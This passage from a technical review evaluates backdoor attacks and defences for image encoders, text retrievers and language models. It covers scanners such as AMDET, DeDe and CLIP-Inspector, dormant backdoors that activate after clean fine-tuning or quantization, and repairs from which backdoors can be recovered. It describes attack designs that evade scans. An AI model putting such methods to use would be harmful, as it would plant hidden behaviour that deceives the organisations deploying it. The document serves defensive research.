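A false-alarm rate of 13% is a problem if backdoors are rare. If 1% of the CLIP checkpoints on a sharing site were backdoored, a scan of 10,000 would correctly flag 92 and wrongly flag about 1,300. The rate may also be higher than 13%. In a separate set of CLIP tests with the same thresholds and number of captions, precision was only 75.65%, which by the same calculation means AMDET flagged about 31% of clean encoders.

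AMDET needs no knowledge of the trigger, target or training data, but it does need an anchor, a trustworthy model related to the suspect one. Removing the comparison with this anchor cut the share of backdoored encoders that AMDET caught from 97% to zero.

The researchers base their claim that AMDET is robust to adaptive attacks on one kind of attack. They trained backdoored encoders to keep the token vectors in triggered sentences from becoming similar, with 75 encoders at each attack strength. AMDET still caught 96% to 97% of them, and the backdoors worked at least 97.5% of the time. But the researchers do not report how far the token vectors moved apart, so the attack may have been too weak to remove the sign it targeted. The attack also did not target AMDET's other two search goals.

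### Backdoor-like features that nobody planted

Wang and colleagues' search also found a vector that behaved like a trigger in OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder. When they added the vector to prompts for an image generator that uses this encoder, the generator produced almost the same picture whatever the other words were. The researchers call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single input changes that mislead an ordinary model on many inputs.

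A search for trigger-like behaviour alone would therefore flag clean encoders too. AMDET tries to distinguish planted features from natural ones by moving the vector slightly in different directions and checking how the search's loss changes. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around a planted feature, with the vector at the bottom, because the attacker deliberately shaped that region during training. The loss surface is irregular around a natural feature.

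AMDET measures this by the curvature at many nearby points, in two directions at each. Both curvatures are positive in a bowl such as x² + y², while a saddle such as x² − y² has one positive and one negative. AMDET flags an encoder only if at least 80% of these curvatures are positive and the vector takes over nearly all the test captions. When the researchers lowered the 80% threshold to 60%, AMDET caught every backdoored encoder but also flagged more than half of the clean ones, which reduced its precision to 63%.

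Because of these features, "clean" can mean either that nobody planted a backdoor or that no small input change can take control of the output. The official CLIP may be clean in the first sense, but it isn't in the second. AMDET looks for planted backdoors and deliberately ignores features that look natural. An attacker who could give a planted backdoor irregular surroundings might get it classed as natural, and the adaptive test did not cover this.

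Wang and colleagues treat the official CLIP model as clean but do not prove that it is. It was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet, and they cite earlier work in which poisoning less than 0.0001% of the training data, equivalent to fewer than 400 of CLIP's pairs, was enough to plant a backdoor. Nothing suggests that anyone did this to CLIP. AMDET looks for disagreement with the official model, its anchor, so it is poorly suited to finding a backdoor that both models share. It is better at detecting one that someone added to a trusted model.

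The danger a natural feature poses to users depends on whether real text can activate it. Someone can type a planted trigger, but the vector found in CLIP is artificial, and the researchers do not identify a word or phrase with the same effect.

### Rebuilding the input from its embedding

DeDe, an input filter by Hou and colleagues, checks whether an image and its embedding match. It trains a decoder network to rebuild the image from the suspect encoder's embedding and a few visible patches of the original. DeDe hides 90% of the image in training and usually 99% in testing, so the decoder must rely mainly on the embedding. If an image of a cat contains a trigger that gives it the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder produces something unlike the cat. DeDe measures the error as the squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images.

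The following AUROCs come from tests in which half the images carried a trigger. The last column shows DeDe with a decoder trained on images from a different dataset.

| Attack | Trigger | ASSET | DeDe | DeDe, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Patch | 97.8% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| DRUPE | Patch | 85.8% | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| CTRL | Hard to see | 79.9% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| CLIP Backdoor | Patch | 55.5% | 100% | 100% |
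| BadCLIP | Hard to see | 77.3% | 92.5% | 79.8% |

DeDe detected DRUPE slightly better than it detected BadEncoder, even though DRUPE hides its embeddings among ordinary ones. For its attack to work, DRUPE still has to give an image of one thing the embedding of another, such as a cat the embedding of an aeroplane, and that embedding is not ordinary for a cat.

Some of the results depend on knowledge that a defender lacks. The researchers changed DeDe's settings for CTRL. In the balanced tests with the original dataset, the share of triggered images caught and the share of clean images flagged add up to almost exactly 100% for every attack. This suggests that the researchers chose the threshold at which both error rates are equal, and finding that threshold requires labelled examples.

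When 1% of images carried a trigger, DeDe caught 98.5% of DRUPE's triggered images and flagged 3.1% of clean images. At those rates, about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Hou and colleagues do not report an adaptive attack.

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea but compares what the images show instead of their pixels. An embedding loses much of an image's detail, so even a good reconstruction of a clean photo may have the object in a different place. DEFUSE adapts a pretrained diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, so that the suspect encoder's embedding guides the generation. It then uses a separate reference encoder, such as the public model DINOv2, to compare the generated picture with the original, and flags the input if the two show different things.

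Chen and colleagues report that DEFUSE substantially outperforms earlier detectors on both image-only and image–caption encoders. They also report that it withstands adaptive attackers who know the whole method, and they attribute this to the robustness of diffusion models. Like AMDET, DEFUSE needs a trustworthy second model, though its reference encoder doesn't have to be related to the suspect one.

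### What a retrieval backdoor cannot hide

The same mismatch limits how well an attacker can hide a backdoor in a text retriever. Suppose three clean queries have embeddings at 1, 5 and 9, and a trigger moves them to 5, 9 and 1. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups is zero because they contain the same points, yet every query is now in the wrong place. A backdoor can make triggered queries look ordinary as a group, but each one must still end up closer to the wrong documents than to the right one.

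But the required movement can be small. In the "Middlemarch" example, the George Eliot biography scored 0.82 on the plain query and the cathedral guide scored 0.31. If all the embeddings have length 1, the query's embedding must turn by at least 18.5 degrees before the guide overtakes the biography. The old and new embeddings could still have a cosine similarity of 0.95. AMDET counts a caption as taken over only when this similarity falls below zero, which requires a turn of more than 90 degrees. Its thresholds could therefore miss a backdoor that changes a retriever's results.

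A backdoor that only suppresses evidence may need to change embeddings even less. In a collection of millions of passages, the correct passage often has close competitors, and a slight change in the query embedding's direction could push it out of the top 20. The triggered queries also don't have to cluster around one target, which is the pattern DECREE looks for.

Three kinds of check could use the mismatch. The first is the query-by-query comparison with a trusted retriever described earlier, which works even if the two models arrange their embeddings differently. Second, a text version of DeDe or DEFUSE could reconstruct a query from its embedding and test whether the meaning has changed. Third, a separate model could read each query alongside the returned documents and judge whether they are relevant.

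The evidence for these checks comes mostly from encoders other than text retrievers. DeDe and DEFUSE work on images, and AMDET's comparison with an anchor works on the text encoders of image–caption models. Xu and colleagues' adapted trigger inversion is the closest of the text-retriever tests described earlier. It also uses a clean reference, but it searches for a single suspicious vector. None of those retriever studies reports comparing two retrievers' results query by query or reconstructing queries from embeddings.

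## Dormant backdoors that appear after clean fine-tuning

The scanners described so far examine a model as its publisher released it. Many organisations then fine-tune the model on their own documents, which changes the weights that were scanned. An accurate scan of the downloaded file can therefore be wrong about the model they deploy.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, built an image encoder whose trigger worked on 0.01% of images at release and on 87.05% after the user fine-tuned it on clean data. Most of the defences they tried failed, but one scanner, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five CLIP models it examined, and its repair removed nearly all of the trigger's effect.

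### Surviving fine-tuning and appearing because of it

Some backdoors work at release and keep working after fine-tuning. *BadPre* (2021) describes one in text encoders such as BERT that remains when the user adds a few layers for a task and trains on clean data. Xu and colleagues' retriever backdoor also survived clean fine-tuning.

Not all backdoors survive fine-tuning. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian signs. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and one that an attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after a single pass through the data. A third, built into the network's structure instead of its weights, remained. In another experiment, it survived even when the researchers reset every weight and trained the network from scratch.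 Someone who downloads custom model code along with a checkpoint therefore has to check the code too.

A dormant backdoor has little or no effect when the model is released and a strong effect after fine-tuning. Researchers have to measure both to show that a backdoor is dormant, since a high success rate after fine-tuning could also come from one that was active all along. Scanning a downloaded model with trigger inversion can in principle find an active backdoor, but it may miss a dormant one because the input change it searches for doesn't do anything yet.

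### Earlier attempts, and when they fail

*Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced Latent Backdoor, which targets an output label that the model doesn't have yet. In a face recognition system, for example, the label might be an employee whom a company will add later. The company completes the backdoor itself when it adds that person and trains the last layers. The attack relies on the earlier layers staying unchanged. According to Jin and colleagues, its success rate falls from 99% to 0% when the user trains all layers.

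Latent Backdoor is dormant only because the classifier can't yet output the target label. The network already represents triggered images much like images of the target. A retriever outputs the embedding itself, so this kind of backdoor would change its results from the start, and embedding scans could look for it at release.

NeuBA, a later attack, ties a trigger to a fixed internal representation and also relies on the user leaving part of the encoder unchanged. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned all of a NeuBA-backdoored model on satellite images, it misclassified 7.46% of triggered images and 7.43% of clean ones, so the trigger no longer had any measurable effect.

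In *Hibernated Backdoor*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a backdoor that stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the model on their own device. They tested it with seven detection schemes and report that existing repairs cannot remove it. Jin and colleagues say the backdoor depends on the user's task being similar to the task the model originally learned.

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, brought the idea to language models with FAB, a method that prepares a model for the kinds of weight change that fine-tuning causes. In FAB's main form, the fine-tuned model misbehaves on ordinary requests with no trigger in the input, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The researchers also made a version that responds to a keyword.

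Before fine-tuning, a fast-food brand appeared in 0.3% of answers from Phi-2, one of their models. After fine-tuning on programming, mathematics or medical questions, it appeared in 44% to 65%. The rate was only 0.6% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The researchers say this is because Alpaca's examples work directly against the planted behaviour.

Results with a small Llama model were mixed, although Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to the user's choices. With the usual settings, the brand name appeared in 13% to 44% of answers, depending on the dataset. Doubling the learning rate reduced this to between 0.2% and 2.3%, and switching to another common optimizer, SGD, reduced it to 0.4%. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, the rate was 0.2% to 8.8%. The outcome for any one user could therefore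 depend on an ordinary choice such as the learning rate, but an attacker who publishes a popular model needs only some users to pick settings that favour the attack.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these tests covered only models of up to three billion parameters. Many text retrievers are smaller than that, so the size limit is little reassurance to their users.

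### From 0.01% to 87%

Jin and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would still appear when the user trains every layer on a new kind of image. Their method prepares the encoder for the user's likely task and suppresses the triggered behaviour before release. They took encoders trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned them on house numbers (SVHN), satellite scenes (RESISC) or tissue slides (Camelyon17). The attacker and the user had different images from the same collection.

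The table shows attack success rates for two ResNet image networks. The satellite task has 45 classes, and the attacker's target is "parking lot". NeuBA has no target, so any wrong label counts as a success for it.

| Attack | House numbers, at release | House numbers, after fine-tuning | Satellite, at release | Satellite, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Backdoor | Not reported | Not reported | 1.27% | 2.26% |
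| NeuBA | Not reported | Not reported | 97.81% | 7.46% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 11.65% | 53.81% | 6.96% | 12.30% |
| FAB | 99.94% | 52.33% | 97.25% | 22.40% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 7.24% | 54.10% | 0.01% | 87.05% |

On satellite images, Poison-then-Hide far outperformed the other attacks. The fine-tuned network classified 92.87% of clean images correctly, about the same as the networks with the older attacks, so its accuracy would not have worried the user.

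On house numbers, Hibernated Backdoor was also mostly dormant at release and then did almost exactly as well as the new attack. On tissue slides, Hibernated Backdoor, FAB and Poison-then-Hide all ended above 97% with the same network. So the older attacks don't always fail under full fine-tuning, and much of the new attack's advantage comes from the satellite task. Jin and colleagues also had to adapt FAB from language models to images. Unlike the original, their version was fully active at release, so it may not be a fair test of that method.

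The 0.01% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the released network classified only 2.09% of clean satellite images correctly, about what guessing among 45 classes would achieve. It could barely recognise parking lots, so it had little opportunity to mistake other things for them. Suppression did have some effect, since random guessing would still produce "parking lot" about 2% of the time. A more demanding test would keep the released encoder fixed, train only a new classifier on top of it, and then add the trigger. If the trigger worked, the backdoor was already present in the released encoder's embeddings.

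Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why fine-tuning brings the behaviour back. Their mathematical results set conditions under which a user's training stays close to the attacker's simulation of it, but do not explain the mechanism.

### How much the attacker has to guess

The attacker must anticipate the user's task well enough to collect similar images and choose a target that will be among the user's classes. To test how close this guess must be, Jin and colleagues had the attacker prepare with RESISC while the user fine-tuned on UC Merced, another satellite collection that also includes parking lots.

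They used a stricter measure for this test, because the ordinary success rate counts triggered images that belong to the target class anyway. Their flip rate considers only images from other classes:

flip rate = images that change to the target when the trigger is added / all images from other classes

An image that the classifier already mistakes for the target doesn't count as changed in the flip rate, so the flip rate can be much lower than the ordinary success rate. On tissue slides, which have only two classes, Latent Backdoor had an ordinary success rate of 57% and a flip rate of 2%.

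On UC Merced, Poison-then-Hide had a flip rate of 87% with a ResNet-50, 49% with CLIP and 40% with DINOv2, so a moderate mismatch did not defeat the attack. The attack failed under a larger mismatch in the next test, where the attacker prepared with photographs of house numbers and the researchers then switched to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with the same ten labels.

| User fine-tunes on | Test images | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
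|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.37% | 45.22% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.18% | 1.07% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.39% | 0.04% |

The backdoor never appeared, although the classifier learned handwritten digits almost perfectly. The attacker knew that the user would classify digits, but these digits looked different from the ones the attacker had planned for.

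Having much more clean data than the attacker, by contrast, did not protect the user. When the attacker had 3,000 house-number images and the user had about 200 times as many, the trigger still worked 55% of the time. Training on the same images the attacker had used to plant the backdoor, without the trigger and with their correct labels, did remove it. The trigger's success rate fell from 99.65% to zero when the user's data included all 919 of these images. With a quarter of them, the rate averaged 47% but varied greatly between runs. A user can't arrange this without knowing which images the attacker chose, though it could happen by chance if both use the same public dataset.

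Jin and colleagues also tried LoRA on images of house numbers. The user trained only 2.54% of the network's parameters, and the trigger worked on 55% of images, about the same as after full fine-tuning. They caution against generalising from this single run.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, claim that an attacker does not need to know the user's task. They planted the backdoor in CLIP models using only ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, then fine-tuned the models on five other datasets, mostly with LoRA. The trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. When they fine-tuned the full model in a related test, the trigger worked 96.5% of the time.

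The user's images were closer to the attacker's in this experiment than in the handwriting one, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. The five datasets contain photographs of objects, pets, flowers, food and scenes, all of which resemble parts of ImageNet. The researchers also used the first class of each dataset as the target, so the attacker apparently still had to know one class that the user would have. The results show that an attacker may not need the user's data or a close copy of it, but not that the backdoor would appear on X-rays or handwriting.

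### Detectors and repairs that did not work

Jin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and DECREE on ten clean networks, on five networks with the dormant backdoor, and on the same five after fine-tuning. Neither scanner flagged any clean or dormant network. After fine-tuning, DECREE flagged none of the five and Neural Cleanse flagged one. Neural Cleanse did not rank the real target among that network's five most suspicious classes, so it probably flagged the network by chance.

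These failures are weak evidence that dormancy hides the backdoor, since both scanners also missed nearly all the fine-tuned networks, in which the backdoor was fully active. The trigger's shape is a likelier cause. Neural Cleanse and DECREE look for small patches, but this trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image, like the one in the CTRL attack, which DECREE also missed. The samples are also small. A scanner that catches 45% of such networks would still miss all of a group of five about one time in twenty.

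DeDe, the filter that rebuilds an image from its embedding, performed close to chance. It rejected 79% of clean images for a ResNet-50 and 89% for CLIP, which would make either model unusable.

The researchers then tested repairs, including Fine-Pruning, which they used to remove the least active fifth of the channels in the later layers. They also tried MIMIC, which trains the suspect encoder to imitate a reference encoder. MIMIC gives more weight to layers whose features share more information with the final embedding. The reference was either a clean encoder or, for users who don't have one, a pruned encoder. The table shows the trigger's success rate on satellite images.

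| Repair | Applied to | Right after repair | After further clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Released model | 0.01% | 87.05% |
| Fine-Pruning | Released model | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| Fine-Pruning | Fine-tuned model | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Released model | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Fine-tuned model | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Released model | 3.80% | 47.49% |
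| MIMIC, pruned reference | Fine-tuned model | 2.89% | 25.06% |

For the released model, the third column is almost meaningless. The trigger had no effect before the repair, so a low rate afterwards does not show that the repair worked. The last column shows what a user would experience, and the backdoor returned every time.

All of the repairs still lowered the trigger's success rate from the 87% it would otherwise have reached, and each worked better on a model that the user had already fine-tuned than on the released one. MIMIC with a clean encoder as its reference did best, at 6.70%, though a user who has a clean encoder could fine-tune that instead. Pruning the fine-tuned network also cut its clean accuracy from 93% to 62%, and the extra training that recovered the accuracy also restored much of the backdoor.

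The backdoor's success rate was still 99.85% after MARTINI, which reconstructs triggers and trains the model to resist them, and fell to 81.50% after clean fine-tuning. The paper describes this as a test on a fine-tuned model, but the starting figures match those of the network before its backdoor was suppressed, so the test may not show how MARTINI handles the model a user would have.

### The scanner that worked

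CLIP-Inspector flagged all five CLIP models that Jin and colleagues gave it. Its repair cut the trigger's success rate to 2.15% and kept clean accuracy at 95.07%. About one in 45 satellite images shows a parking lot, so a clean classifier would also label roughly 2% of triggered images as parking lots. The repair therefore seems to have removed the trigger's effect almost completely.

For each class, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for a faint change to the whole image that makes the model choose that class. It runs the search on unlabelled images unrelated to the user's task, then scores the classes by how often the change succeeds and by how large a margin. This search fits Poison-then-Hide's trigger much better than a search for a small patch, which probably explains why CLIP-Inspector succeeded where Neural Cleanse failed.

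In its developers' tests, the scanner found 94% of poisoned models using 1,000 images. They acknowledge some false alarms and haven't tested it on triggers that depend on an image's meaning. Jin and colleagues report no scans of clean CLIP models, so we can't tell from their five detections how often their adapted version would raise a false alarm. They also don't report fine-tuning the model again after this repair, the test that Fine-Pruning and MIMIC failed.

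The researchers appear to have run CLIP-Inspector after fine-tuning, because the repaired models reached 95% accuracy on satellite images, whereas the released CLIP model scored about 2%. The result is therefore good evidence that a suitable scanner can find this backdoor once it is active, but not that the same scanner would find it in the downloaded file.

Li and colleagues' backdoor got past seven defences, and they argue that such tools assume a backdoor is already active. That suggests they ran the tools only before fine-tuning. Their plots of the model's outputs show triggered images scattered among the ordinary classes before fine-tuning and packed into one cluster afterwards, so detectors that look for clusters might well have caught the backdoor in the fine-tuned model.

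### A retriever tuned on company documents

These experiments used image models and generative language models, so applying their results to text retrievers requires inference. The closest evidence is Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning test, but their backdoor was active from the start.

An attacker could guess the fine-tuning task more easily for a retriever than for an image model. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes a retriever trains it to match questions with passages, whereas users of an image model might want to classify tumours or traffic signs. The attacker can narrow the guess further by advertising the checkpoint for a particular field, such as law or medicine, and preparing it with public texts from that field. Legal contracts from two companies may differ less than house numbers and handwritten digits do, but the image results don't show how much difference would make the attack fail.

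Choosing a target would be harder for a retrieval model than for a classifier, because an attacker can easily predict a class such as "parking lot" but can't know which documents a company's private collection contains. A backdoor that pushes the right evidence down the ranking needs no particular target, so it seems the more plausible candidate for a dormant version.

Keeping the backdoor dormant would also be harder in a retriever. The satellite classifier couldn't do its task at release, but a published retriever has to work immediately. Its triggered queries would need to return the right documents before fine-tuning and the wrong ones afterwards, even though the user's training rewards correct rankings throughout. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate or LoRA might also change the weights too little to activate the backdoor, as often happened in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests.

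Researchers could test this by planting such a backdoor, fine-tuning the retriever on a collection like a company's, and measuring retrieval with and without the trigger before and after fine-tuning. They would also need to fine-tune a clean retriever on the same documents, because adding a word to a query can change any retriever's results. If, after fine-tuning, the backdoored retriever finds the right document for 88% of plain queries and 35% of triggered ones, while the clean retriever drops from 88% to 84%, the backdoor accounts for about 49 of the 53 points lost. If the trigger lowered the backdoored retriever's score by only four points before fine-tuning, the backdoor was dormant then.

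### Scanning again after fine-tuning

An organisation that fine-tunes a retriever should scan the fine-tuned version, even if the downloaded model passed a scan, and should scan again each time it retrains the model on newer documents. Scanning the download is still useful because it can detect an active backdoor before anyone spends money on training.

Gloaguen and colleagues give similar advice for language models. The behaviours they planted appeared after a few hundred training steps, so a short trial run may be enough to expose them. They also suggest adding random noise to the weights, or quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits), to bring out hidden behaviour with less compute.

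These shortcuts suit behaviour that shows up on ordinary requests, where a tester can read the answers. The tester would miss a backdoor with a trigger, even after it became active, unless they happened to use the trigger. The trial therefore has to end with a scan, and the choice of scanner matters as much as the timing. Repeating Neural Cleanse after fine-tuning would have caught one of Jin and colleagues' five networks, and repeating DECREE would have caught none.

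Quantization can also activate an attack. The survey of fine-tuning security describes a language model that behaves normally at full precision but becomes malicious when the user quantizes it to run locally. If an organisation compresses its retriever to save memory, the compressed version is the one to scan.

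## Repairs that leave the backdoor recoverable

A repair can bring the attack success rate close to zero by removing the backdoor, or by only breaking the link between the trigger and the result the attacker wants. In the second case, further training can restore the backdoor. For example, when Jin and colleagues repaired backdoored image encoders with Fine-Pruning or MIMIC and then fine-tuned them, much of the backdoor returned.

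Researchers test whether a repaired model still has a recoverable backdoor in two ways. They compare its internal responses with those of the backdoored model and a clean one, or they measure how much retraining it takes to bring the behaviour back. The repair has removed the backdoor if the model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it, and has only suppressed it if the model relearns it much faster. Both tests require the real trigger, which the user of a downloaded model doesn't have.

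### Comparing internal responses

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, introduced a measure called the backdoor existence coefficient. They first use TAC, the measure of how strongly a neuron reacts to the trigger, to find the backdoor's neurons in each layer. They then feed triggered images to the backdoored, repaired and clean networks and compare how these neurons respond. The similarity s is 1 when two networks treat the same images as alike and the same images as different. The coefficient is the average over all layers of

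[s(repaired, backdoored) − s(clean, backdoored)] / [1 − s(clean, backdoored)]

The score is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored network is 0.8 in the repaired network and 0.4 in the clean one, its score is (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.67.

The researchers planted seven kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and applied six repairs. The coefficient often stayed high even when attack success was near zero. It was especially high for FST, which resets the network's final layer and fine-tunes the model. FST reduced the average attack success rate to 2.4%, but the earlier layers still responded to the trigger much as before, as would be expected if the backdoor had been disconnected.

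Some of the similarity between the repaired and backdoored networks may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, whereas the clean one comes from a separate training run.

Zhu, Liang and Wu tried slightly altered versions of each trigger on the repaired networks to find out whether the remaining responses could still do harm. The table shows average attack success on CIFAR-10 for a tester who can read the network's weights. The average was 98% before repair.

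| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, used as a repair | 57.2% | 97.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% |

These figures overstate how much of the backdoor was left, because small, carefully chosen changes can mislead almost any image network. On the same dataset, the altered triggers worked on clean networks 85% of the time, compared with an average of 94% on repaired ones. The evidence that some of the backdoor remained is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where the rates were 40% for clean networks and 71% for repaired ones.

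The researchers also tested CLIP, which resembles a retriever more than an image classifier does. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced average attack success from 93% to 57%, and CleanCLIP, a repair designed for such models, reduced it to 27%. Altered triggers raised the rates back to 92% and 80%, respectively. Neither repair had brought the rate close to zero, so these results are stronger evidence of weak repairs than of hidden remnants.

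### Counting the poisoned examples

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired image classifiers with five methods, then retrained each classifier for five passes over 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned. The original attacks had poisoned 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 5%.

The researchers included two controls. One was a clean network given the same retraining. The other was an exact repair, in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with their correct labels. The table averages the results for four attacks on a ResNet-18.

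| Network | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact repair | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| i-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

All five repairs look about as good as the exact one by the usual measure, but after retraining they look almost as bad as no repair.

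The comparison with the clean network makes this result convincing, because it shows that a handful of poisoned images can't plant these backdoors in a model that never had them. The number has to stay small, because a recovery test with too many poisoned examples measures how easily a model learns a new backdoor. Min and colleagues report that ten images with the BadNets trigger, twice as many as they used, would have noticeably raised attack success in the clean network too.

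The two kinds of measurement don't always agree. Zhu, Liang and Wu found relatively low coefficients for i-BAU, yet the backdoors in models repaired with i-BAU came back most completely in the retraining test. The groups used slightly different networks and attacks, but a low coefficient evidently isn't enough to show that a backdoor is gone.

### Moving the weights further away

Min and colleagues explain the recovery by how far a repair moves the network's weights. They mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks,

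W(t) = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_repaired

and measured attack success as t went from 1 to 0. For the ordinary repairs, it climbed above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mix. For the exact repair, it stayed low until their share passed 80%. The ordinary repairs had stopped at the first point where the trigger no longer worked, still close to the weights where it did.

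Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), makes the repair continue. The defender uses trigger inversion to construct approximate triggered images and gives them their correct labels. Training on these soon stops being useful, because the network already classifies them correctly. PAM therefore calculates each correction at a point slightly back towards the backdoored weights W₀,

W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

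where the backdoor is still partly active and there are errors to learn from. It then applies that correction to the current weights W. A larger ρ pushes the network further from the backdoored one but costs more accuracy.

After retraining, average attack success was 4.6% on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Min and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as around 2%, which is right for CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%. They also used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way, although they found that the exact value mattered little above 0.3.

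PAM did much worse when another group tested it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the retraining test on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks, including several that make the network use similar features for triggered and clean images. The unrepaired networks classified 90.3% of clean images correctly.

| Repair | Attack success after repair | After retraining | Clean accuracy after repair |
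|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repair | 0.4% | 10.0% | 87.4% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 83.1% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| RNP | 27.2% | 53.0% | 84.6% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

Zhu, Wei and colleagues blame PAM's trigger inversion, which has difficulty reconstructing triggers when the backdoor's features overlap with ordinary ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because even after PAM had reduced the simple BadNets attack's success rate to 0%, retraining brought it back to 58%, compared with 4% in Min and colleagues' test.

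BI-BAU is the group's own repair. It searches for changes to clean images that push the network in the backdoor's direction while preserving what the images show, then trains the network to label the changed images correctly. The idea comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill when it learns a new one. Forgetting is strongest when the new task uses the same features as the old one, so the repair should share as many features as possible with the backdoor and as few as possible with ordinary classification.

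On average, BI-BAU nearly matched the exact repair but lost six points of clean accuracy. Results for individual attacks varied more, and one attack, SIG, returned to 34%. Surprisingly, retraining after the exact repair brought the Refool attack back to 71%. Either training on the real trigger hadn't removed that backdoor, or Refool is unusually easy to relearn.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) describes another repair, which has a weaker record. The repair's developers tested it on traffic signs by altering the inputs instead of retraining the model. It was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM and slightly more vulnerable than SAU, and attack success stayed below 50% in only half of the settings.

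Most of this evidence comes from tests on small images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. When they tested a selection of defences, good results on easy datasets did not carry over to harder ones.

### Removing directions from the weights

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (October 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran recovery tests on much larger models, called vision-language models, which read an image and a text prompt and write an answer. Developers often adapt these models to a task by training only the adapter, the part that passes image features to the language model.

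Yang and colleagues studied the weight update ΔW, the fine-tuned weights minus the public pretrained ones. They split it into directions, ranked them by size, and compared the largest ones with those from clean fine-tuning. Most lay within 30 degrees of a direction in the clean update, but with each of six attacks, one was more than 70 degrees away. They call such directions hijacked, because the backdoor appears to use them in place of ordinary learning. Removing them cut attack success to 0%.

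A defender has no clean version of the suspect model to compare with, so the repair, OrthoPurify, makes a rough substitute by training the pretrained weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples. That is enough to show which way ordinary training would go. OrthoPurify marks every direction in the suspect update that is more than 50 degrees from the substitute's, collects these in a matrix D, and subtracts them:

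W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

The procedure took 46 seconds in one test. Across two models, two tasks and six attacks, it reduced attack success to 0% every time, usually with little loss of answer quality. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left attack success anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the choice of directions matters.

This approach also provides a way to measure what a repair leaves behind. If ΔW′ is the update after repair, the share of the hijacked part that remains is

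r = Σ ‖ΔW′ · D‖² / Σ ‖ΔW · D‖²

summed over the layers. Suppose the update has a length of 2.0 along a hijacked direction and a repair shortens it to 1.95. Then r = 3.80 / 4.00, or 0.95, and the backdoor's direction is almost intact. Yang and colleagues found values of at least 0.93 for clean fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP, and at most 0.17 for OrthoPurify. In one of these models, Fine-Pruning had reduced the BadNets backdoor's success from 99.4% to 0.6%. By the usual measure it had worked, while nearly all of the hijacked part was still in the weights.

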